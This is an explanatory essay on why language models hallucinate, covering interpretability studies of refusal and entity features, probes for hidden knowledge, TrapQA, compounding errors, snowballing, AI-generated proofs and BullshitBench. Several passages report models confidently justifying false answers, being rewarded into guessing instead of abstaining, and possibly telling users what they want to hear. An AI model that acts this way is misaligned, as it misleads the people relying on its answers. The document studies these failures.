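Calling a chatbot's output "bullshit" attributes its errors to indifference to truth, and the label applies to its true statements as much as to its false ones. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, a post about a critique of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument, calls the label a category error because Frankfurt's concept presupposes a speaker who can know and care about truth. Hicks and colleagues can reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. A rock lacks that concern too, but they exclude it because it doesn't produce text that looks like assertion.

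Pocket calculators are a harder case for the claim that chatbots produce bullshit. A calculator has no concern for truth either, yet nobody would call its answers bullshit. The relevant difference must be that engineers designed the calculator to be correct and, on this view, designed the chatbot to be convincing. "Bullshit" is then a judgement about developers' aims, and it becomes less apt the more they reward correct answers.

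None of these words fits GPT-3's failed multiplication particularly well or covers an answer that is true but leaves out the main point. "Hallucination" is still the usual term, and it does little harm if people define it as a false or unsupported statement, whatever the cause.

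## The unused-knowledge view: the model often holds the fact and fails to apply it

A model can get a question wrong and then, in a fresh conversation, correctly state the fact that rules out its answer. Gaps in the training text can't explain such an error. On the unused-knowledge view, many false answers occur because the model fails to apply a fact it holds. The view also covers cases where a model contains a signal that it lacks a fact but answers anyway.

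### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question or declines. They approximated the model with a second network built from 30 million features, which are units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to concepts people recognise. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then checked the results by changing the features' activity in the original model. For example, features for Texas help the model complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

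They then asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. Without the formatting that marks a chat, the model continued the sentence with "Pickleball". In a chat, its output was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features active in any chat switch this group on, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model output "Basketball".

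Switching on the "known answer" features made the model name seemingly random sports for Batkin, including chess. Suppressing them sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism seems to misfire when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper for him too. This could also explain why three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but that is a guess and assumes they recognised his name.

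Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. Their account suggests that switching on the "unfamiliar name" features should make the model decline the Jordan question, but it did not. They also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, so they think they have found only part of the mechanism. Further work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes this research, found the opposite failure. When the model played a child, its "I don't know" feature became more active, although it could normally answer the question.

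Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

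separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. For both known and unknown entities, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so that it had to work for songs as well as players. The best "known" feature was active on *12 Angry Men*, while the best "unknown" feature was active on the nonexistent *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

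The researchers then added the "unknown" feature to the internal state of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some before, and even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the feature from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent a birthday for a made-up player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

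Ferrando and colleagues had identified both features in the version of the model that had only been pretrained. Post-training therefore seems to use a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the model has already learned, so developers who want a model to abstain don't have to teach it that distinction from scratch. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about it. If a misspelling or an odd context made a familiar name look unfamiliar, the model might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it had.

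### Signals that an answer is wrong

Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on ten sets of questions. On each set, they trained a probe, like the one in the robot experiment, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its answer was right. The signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

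Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On trivia, mathematics and a test of gender stereotypes, the probes for two chat models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The best method based on the answer's token probabilities scored between 0.53 and 0.89.

Orgad and colleagues next sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. If a model answers "New Haven" 25 times and "Hartford" five times, a majority vote picks New Haven, but a probe that reads the model's internal state may pick Hartford, the correct answer. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the probe raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. They suggest that the mechanisms favouring likely answers may override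 those favouring true ones.

*Inside-Out* (2025) examines a more extreme case. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks possible answers more accurately than any score based on the model's outputs. In three models, the internal score found on average 40 per cent more knowledge, in relative terms. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, yet in some cases the internal score identified the right answer perfectly once the researchers supplied it. In those cases, the model can recognise the right answer but practically never produces it, so choosing among its own answers can't help.

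These results have three weaknesses as evidence that a model knows what is true. First, probes transfer poorly. When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different set of questions from the one used to train it, it seldom beat the best method based on token probabilities. Probes did transfer between some sets that needed the same skill, such as recalling facts. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill. A developer would therefore need labelled examples for every kind of task, and it is unclear how to label a survey of research as simply right or wrong.

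A probe may also detect familiarity instead of truth. Ferrando and colleagues' features detect familiarity by design, separating names the model can give information about from names it can't. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case where the name was familiar but the answer was false. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and altering the model's entity features still had the usual effect.

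Orgad and colleagues' test is harder to explain away, because they used their probe to choose between answers to the same question. A set of popular myths could show whether the probe tracks truth or common belief, but none of their ten datasets consists of such myths. Ben Levinstein, quoted in Communications of the ACM, doubts that today's methods can determine whether a chatbot produced a statement because it "thought it was true" or because the user wanted to hear it.

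Finally, a probe may read a signal that the model doesn't use when it writes its answer. The Anthropic and Gemma studies altered features and saw the answers change, whereas Orgad and colleagues only read the model's internal state. Their results show that the model contains useful information, but not that it would have answered correctly if another process had not interfered.

### Facts that work in only one direction

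Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the direction in which the question is asked. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse.

Next-token prediction helps explain why a model can answer a question about a fact but fail when the question is reversed. Suppose the training text says several times that "Edda Thorvik was the only botanist at the Kelsby museum". Because the name comes first, training raises the probability of the museum given the name, but no term in the training objective raises the probability of the name given the museum. The model may then correctly answer "Where did Edda Thorvik work?" but fail on "Who was the only botanist at the Kelsby museum?"

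Text that states the fact in the other order should help, so the curse probably matters most for obscure people, since little has been written about them. The curse also makes it harder to tell missing knowledge from unused knowledge. A tester who asked only one of the two questions would conclude that the model had the fact or lacked it, depending on which question they chose.

A model can also have two facts and fail to connect them. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University studied requests such as "find the mother of the singer of the hit song Superstition", as Communications of the ACM reports. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers could see it identify Stevie Wonder partway through. It often failed because the name did not reach the later layers in time for them to look up his mother. Larger models have more layers, but they still tended to use the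 first half of them on the first fact. Having the model write out the singer's name before looking for his mother gives it another pass through the layers, though the written steps can also contain errors.

### Two scientists and one deciding fact

Hu, Tong and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to distinguish between facts a model lacks and facts it has but doesn't use (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2026). For the first part, Scientist QA, they selected the most similar pairs from the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out.

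One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the model whether each man had received the prize.

They put 2,925 such questions to four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and without web search.

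| Model and setting | Wrong scientist, all questions | Wrong scientist, when both facts were right | Share of errors made with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
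| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

In every setting, more than a third of the models' errors were on questions where they gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately. These errors can't come from a disagreement with the researchers' records, because the models' separate answers matched those records. The models could also compare two scientists when the prompt included both profiles, making no errors in six of the eight settings.

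Some of the apparent knowledge may still be luck, because a model can guess the answer to a yes/no question. If it knows one of the two facts and guesses the other at random, it will get both right about as often as it gets only one right. Claude at its low setting got exactly one right on 667 questions and both right on 2,233, so up to 667 of the 2,233 might include a lucky guess. If Claude chose the wrong scientist as often on those 667 as when it had only one fact right, they would account for 266 of its 424 errors with both facts right. That would leave 158 errors on the other 1,566 questions, an error rate of about 10 per cent. Luck could therefore explain much of the effect for Claude, but probably not all of it.

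Missing facts also matter a great deal in this test. GPT-5.2 at its high setting chose the wrong scientist on 37 per cent of the questions where it got at least one of the two facts wrong, compared with 6 per cent where it got both right. These rates are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions, since Hu and colleagues picked scientists who were easy to confuse and gave the models no option to abstain. They also warn against comparing Gemini with the other models, because Gemini helped write the questions.

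### Walking to the car wash

Hu and colleagues report that when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short. The models have surely learned that a car wash needs a car, but they don't use that fact in their advice.

The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday choices of this type. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user must decide whether to bring the tractor or walk over. Gemini got 3.6 per cent of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4 per cent. GPT wrote the scenarios and Claude checked them. Some are worded so tersely that a person might misread them too.

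Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error as a competition between two paths. Each path has a key, which is a cue in the prompt, and a task, which is the way of answering that the cue suggests. "50 metres" suggests choosing by distance and leads to "walk", whereas "car wash" suggests getting the car there and leads to "drive". The weight of a path, π, depends on how common it is in the training text:

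π(key, task) = π(key) × π(task | key)

The odds of the wrong answer are then roughly

P(walk) / P(drive) ≈ [π(distance path) / π(car-wash path)] × [P(walk | distance path) / P(drive | car-wash path)]

Suppose that short distances come up nine times as often as car washes in the training text. Suppose also that the choice is based on distance in 80 per cent of the passages about short distances, while 40 per cent of those about car washes concern getting the car there. The first ratio is 9 × 0.8/0.4 = 18. If each path leads to its own answer equally reliably, the second ratio is 1, and the model's answer is "walk" about 95 per cent of the time.

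The result assumes that only these two keys and two tasks have any real weight, that each path almost never leads to the other's answer, and that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct path does. It also assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the paths, so that only their frequency in training matters. This last assumption leads almost directly to the conclusion that the shortcut wins, because a shortcut is by definition the more frequent path.

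Hu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension that lets the prompt multiply or divide each path's weight by at most a factor B. In the worst case for the shortcut, the prompt divides the shortcut's weight by B and multiplies the other path's weight by B, so the shortcut is sure to keep the greater weight only if its original advantage exceeds B². With an advantage of 18, the shortcut keeps the greater weight if B is 4 but might lose it if B is 5. This model is more realistic, but applying it to a commercial chatbot requires measuring B and the frequencies in the chatbot's training text, which Hu and colleagues could not access.

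Hu and colleagues did test a simpler version of the idea, that models prefer whichever scientist is more famous. They measured fame by the length, views and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude at its low setting had an error rate of 17 per cent in those cases and 34 per cent in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must instead be an association between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field.

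That may be right, but they did not measure such associations, and missing knowledge is a simpler explanation. Models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Missing knowledge could also explain why a model that got only one of the two separate facts right chose the wrong scientist more often if it had missed the fact that ruled him out. GPT-5.2 at its high setting chose wrongly 46 per cent of the time when it had missed that fact and 32 per cent when it had missed the other.

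### Whether confidence reveals the error

If a model contains information about its own errors, asking it might reveal that information. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They found this confidence fairly well calibrated.

But a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated without identifying any errors. Orgad and colleagues used the same prompt on two chat models and got AUCs between 0.45 and 0.73, well below those of their probes. When Gemma 2 2B was asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for the unknown ones.

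Numerical confidence ratings were not much better on Scientist QA. Claude's ratings at its high setting averaged 88 out of 100 for right answers and 74 for wrong ones, so a low rating at least suggested a possible error. DeepSeek's ratings without reasoning averaged 85 for both.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2024, relies on disagreement between answers instead. The software samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. In a simple version, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

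semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Edda Thorvik got her doctorate. If all ten answers name Oslo, however they are worded, the entropy of the answers is 0. If five name Oslo and five name Bergen, it is 0.69, and if all ten name different places, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

Semantic entropy, like the two-answer check in the experiment with stated penalties, misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. This may be why it did little better than chance when Hu and colleagues tested it on Scientist QA with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.53 overall and 0.52 on the questions where the model had both facts. Three detectors that use the model's internal state scored between 0.57 and 0.66 on the full set. A checker with access to both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

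Hu and colleagues suggest that a model should identify the condition that decides the answer before it responds, then check its answer against facts it has recalled separately. They have not tested either suggestion. A user can already do this check by hand, by asking in a new chat whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize. But this only works if the user knows which fact decides the question, and they often won't when the answer is long and the subject is unfamiliar.

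## The reasoning view: each step can fail, and later steps build on it

A model that writes out its steps can connect facts it would otherwise leave unconnected, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. On the reasoning view, many false answers begin with one wrong step that the model then builds on. This can happen even when the model has every fact it needs, as when it works out Edda Thorvik's age from the wrong pair of dates.

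### How small error rates add up

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. It concerns autoregressive models, which produce each token from the tokens before it. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), a Japanese page, reprints the posts in which he set it out. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then

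probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to steps of reasoning. If each step is 99 per cent reliable and a task takes 100 steps, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps at which the chance falls this low. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the error rate but can't eliminate the problem, and that solving it would mean giving up autoregressive generation. He still held this view in September 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He told a seminar at NYU that these models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

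The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Errors are likely to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its tasks and has a 2 per cent error rate per step on the other half. Its average error rate per step is still 1 per cent, but it now completes 57 per cent of its 100-step tasks without a mistake.

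Recovery matters more. If the model catches and repairs nine errors in ten as soon as it makes them, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent per step, and 100 steps succeed 0.999¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 90 per cent. This only postpones the decline, since at 1,000 steps the figure is back to 37 per cent. But a model might also repair an error many steps later. Miranda suggests a process in which the answer is either on track or off track and can return. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance that it is on track after n steps is

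r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.09, this levels off at 90 per cent, after which making the task longer does no further harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave like this. Miranda expects it to depend on whether the system includes a strict checker that can reject a bad step.

The result also depends on whether the formula counts tokens or decisions. Most tokens in an argument affect only the wording, and many alternatives would do. A 1,000-token answer that depends on 20 decisions, each 99 per cent reliable, would be right 82 per cent of the time. The formula is therefore a fair warning about long chains of unchecked decisions, but it doesn't show that every long answer from an autoregressive model must fail. LeCun's remedy wouldn't be enough for factual errors either, because the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved also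 applies to systems that don't write one token at a time.

### Defending an early answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) identified a type of question on which the models of the time seldom recovered from a mistake. The study put 1,500 yes/no questions to GPT-4 and an older ChatGPT model. A third of the questions asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and all the numbers were. Another third asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The rest listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was always impossible.

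Both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first word more than 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 17 per cent. Whenever they were wrong, they then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When the researchers asked about such false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its own and ChatGPT 67 per cent.

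Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the model answering before it reasons. A network does a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical results suggest that this isn't enough to test whether a large number is prime, so the first word of the answer is partly a guess. If the model writes "No", it then predicts the rest of the answer from text that includes that word. People rarely write "no" and then argue for "yes", so the model becomes more likely to give a false factorisation than a retraction. An early mistake could persist through a conversation in the same way.

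The low scores are weak evidence about ordinary questions, because the researchers chose problems that a model can't solve in one step. Every question of a given kind also had the same answer, so a model biased towards the wrong answer would fail nearly all of them. GPT-4 did much worse than chance, which suggests that it had such a bias. The follow-up questions also shared one correct answer, "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes. This is a serious problem for the prime number results, but less so for the senator and flight results, where the model had to change from "yes" to "no".

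When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the models made no errors on the senators, at most 10 per cent on the primes and at most 30 per cent on the flights. Most of the original errors therefore came from answering before working through the problem. The remaining errors still snowballed. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that a traveller had three flights from city E, when there were only two, and then chose the one that didn't exist. Sampling more randomly hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, an admission of the mistake and then a correct solution.

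### Familiar fragments

A model may also get a step wrong because it never learned the general method. Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), studied this using tasks such as multiplication and logic puzzles, which they broke into graphs of smaller calculations. To multiply 47 by 6, for example, you work out 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4, then work out 4 × 6 = 24 and add the carried 4 to get 28, which gives 282. The full computation for any number in the graph consists of that number and all the earlier numbers and steps that produced it.

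Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computations needed for each test problem had appeared in the training data, then compared the problems the model got right with those it got wrong. Correct answers were so closely associated with computations common in the training data that they suspected the model was matching patterns instead of using general reasoning. On their account, the model joins fragments of worked solutions from its training data.

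Such a model would do well on short problems and fail on long ones, even though the same method solves both. There are only 8,100 problems that multiply one two-digit number by another, but 8.1 billion that multiply two five-digit numbers, and no training set is likely to cover most of those. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 fits this explanation.

However, common fragments may also be easy, with small digits and few carries, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Pattern matching is also a poor description of models that can now prove new theorems, unless "pattern" includes general methods of proof, in which case it would also describe much of what mathematicians do.

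### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) says that it trains them by reinforcement learning on these chains, and that they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This deals with both conditions behind snowballing, because the model no longer has to commit to an answer in its first word and can retract a bad step.

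The benefit of more reasoning varies widely between models. On the questions about pairs of similar scientists, it removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but few of GPT-5.2's. The largest change has been in mathematics, where an argument can have hundreds of steps and a single wrong step can invalidate it.

### Proofs that look complete

Here is a short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The expression equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even. Therefore the product is divisible by 6.

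The first two statements and the conclusion are all true, but an even number is only guaranteed to be divisible by 2. The proof also needs the fact that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. A grader who checked only the conclusion would give full marks even though the proof lacks its most important step. A biography has the same flaw if all its sentences are true but it omits its subject's main achievement.

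In 2025 many mathematics benchmarks checked only final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) instead examined full proofs by 11 of the best reasoning models of the time, using problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Models had already done very well on the AIME, an American contest that requires only a number as the answer, but the study found "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs. Correct final answers had evidently been a poor guide to the quality of the arguments behind them.

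Grading proofs takes a lot of work because an expert has to follow every claim. To test how well models could do it instead, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected expert-graded solutions to the same olympiad in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They also built a system in which a model repeatedly criticises its own work to produce convincing false proofs. Self-criticism can therefore make a proof more plausible without making it right, if the developer asks for that.

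By then models had moved well beyond school contests. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August the company announced ten results on long-standing open problems. For *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) read 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed, substantive error remaining in any principal result. They did not reconstruct all ten proofs themselves, and some results had more outside confirmation than others. For example, other work confirmed that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false, but nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result, an infinite family of counterexamples.

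On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They fell into 372 families of related results, and many included a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could contain problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, so the warning applied to more than half of them.

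The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify their conditions. The sign error shows how mistakes compound, since one wrong step led to the withdrawal of two further papers that might otherwise have been sound.

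Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge its reliability. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the published families correspond to fewer than a tenth of that number. They don't show how often the model produced a convincing but false proof for the remaining problems.

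### Checking one model with another

One way to find such errors is to have a second model read the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool, OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

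The same paper describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Two Claude models and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, checked an early draft in 12 rounds and found no errors. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each round had independently had an even chance of catching it, all 12 would have missed it only once in 4,096 cases. So either the error was very hard for these systems to detect, or the rounds tended to miss the same kinds of error. Either way, we can't assume, in the compounding argument, that a system catches nine errors in ten just because it has run the check many times.

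In another case from the paper, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify found a major error in it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the repaired proof. These cases were chosen to show what OSVerify can do, so they don't show how many errors it misses or how many sound proofs it rejects.

Other checkers do raise false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 items that an AI judge had marked as errors in proofs by an Opus model, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and wrongly marked a case as missing. When the model tried again on the 26 confirmed errors, it produced an acceptable proof every time. It was evidently able to prove these results, but the first time it lacked a reliable signal that something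 was wrong.

### What a formal check covers

Lean is a much more reliable check than another model's opinion. It rejects a proof of the divisibility result that never deals with the factor of 3, however fluent the explanation is. But Lean checks the statement that someone has entered, which may differ from the one in the paper. If someone entered only the weaker statement that n³ − n is divisible by 2, Lean would accept a correct proof of that.

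Such mismatches are common enough to matter. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 formal statements that researchers had translated by hand and reviewed. For another seven papers, the audits found that the original theorem was false as printed because its authors had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a much larger collection, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections of this type.

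OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, has a related difficulty. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the written paper with its Lean version and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked only the Lean proof, and mathematicians still have to check the written one.

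### Whether reasoning helps with facts

Models that improve at mathematics don't necessarily improve at remembering facts. OpenAI's system card compares o3 and o4-mini with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It gives accuracy and a "hallucination rate" but doesn't state the hallucination rate's denominator. The table assumes that both are shares of all questions, which seems likely because o4-mini's SimpleQA figures are close to those that Kalai and colleagues obtained by counting every question. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting both from 100%.

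| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more right ones. If the assumption about denominators holds, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every 100 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Of its answers, 36 per cent were wrong, compared with 25 per cent for o1. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered question earns none, o3 still scores higher as long as each wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 of a point.

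OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so the numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims both rise. It attributes o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world, and says that it needs more research to understand the causes. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the figures justified the headlines about them, pointing out in *21st April 2025* (Willison, 2025) that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, which had apparently published no further details of it. The comparison also can't show that reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 is a reasoning model too.

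One plausible cause of false answers is the way developers reward reasoning. In training on mathematics, a model may get one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for giving up. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem and at first attempts half of such problems. Under a simple learning rule, each round of training multiplies the odds of an attempt by e^0.05, where 0.05 is the difference in average reward between attempting and giving up. After 100 rounds, the odds have risen from 1 to e⁵, or about 148, and the model attempts more than 99 per cent of the problems. If it lost a point for each wrong answer, it would soon stop attempting them.

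In mathematics, persistence is often the better outcome, because a failed attempt does little harm when a computer can reject it. It becomes a problem if the model carries it over to questions about people, where no computer checks the answer. OpenAI's results for o3 are consistent with this, but they don't separate the effect of the rewards from the effects of other changes between o1 and o3.

However, reasoning training doesn't have to reduce refusals. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason before they answer, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more of the SimpleQA questions that Kalai and colleagues gave both models.

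### Questions built on nonsense

Sometimes the first error is in the user's question. If someone asks how many decibels of lichen the Kelsby museum lost when Thorvik retired, no reasoning can produce a correct number, because decibels don't measure lichen. The model has to reject the question. A model trained to keep working until it finds an answer might instead invent a way to convert lichen into decibels.

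BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of questions like this. Gostev tested more than 80 models, using several levels of reasoning where the model offered them, according to Arena, an organisation that compares AI models. Three other models judge whether each reply clearly challenges the nonsense, partly challenges it or accepts it, and they agree about 80 per cent of the time.

The project's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, gives May 2026 results for the chat version of GPT-5.5 at its default reasoning level. The model clearly challenged 34 of the 100 nonsense questions in the current set, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the first version of the test, it accepted 27 of 55, or about half, so neither figure can serve as a general rate. The results also can't show whether more reasoning would have helped, because they cover only one reasoning level.

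The scale also conflates detecting nonsense with objecting to it plainly. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* analysed 8,000 replies and concluded that the test heavily rewards a clear refusal to engage. A model might detect that decibels don't measure lichen, interpret the question as being about the number of specimens, and answer that instead. Depending on how plainly it mentioned the problem, it could lose marks despite having detected the nonsense. The test is still useful to someone who wants a blunt correction, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed the nonsense.

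### Why proofs improve and birthdays do not

A mathematical proof can be checked using only the statement and the proof itself, so a model can try many times and keep an attempt that passes. If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, and a proof checker such as Lean can identify it. Developers can also use the check in training to reward the model for correct proofs. What the model learns from one successful proof, such as when to try induction or how to split a problem into cases, may help with the next.

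A model that makes 100 random guesses at Thorvik's birthday has a 24 per cent chance of including the right date, but no one could tell from the dates alone which one is right. Rewarding the right guess would teach the model that birthday but not how to find others.

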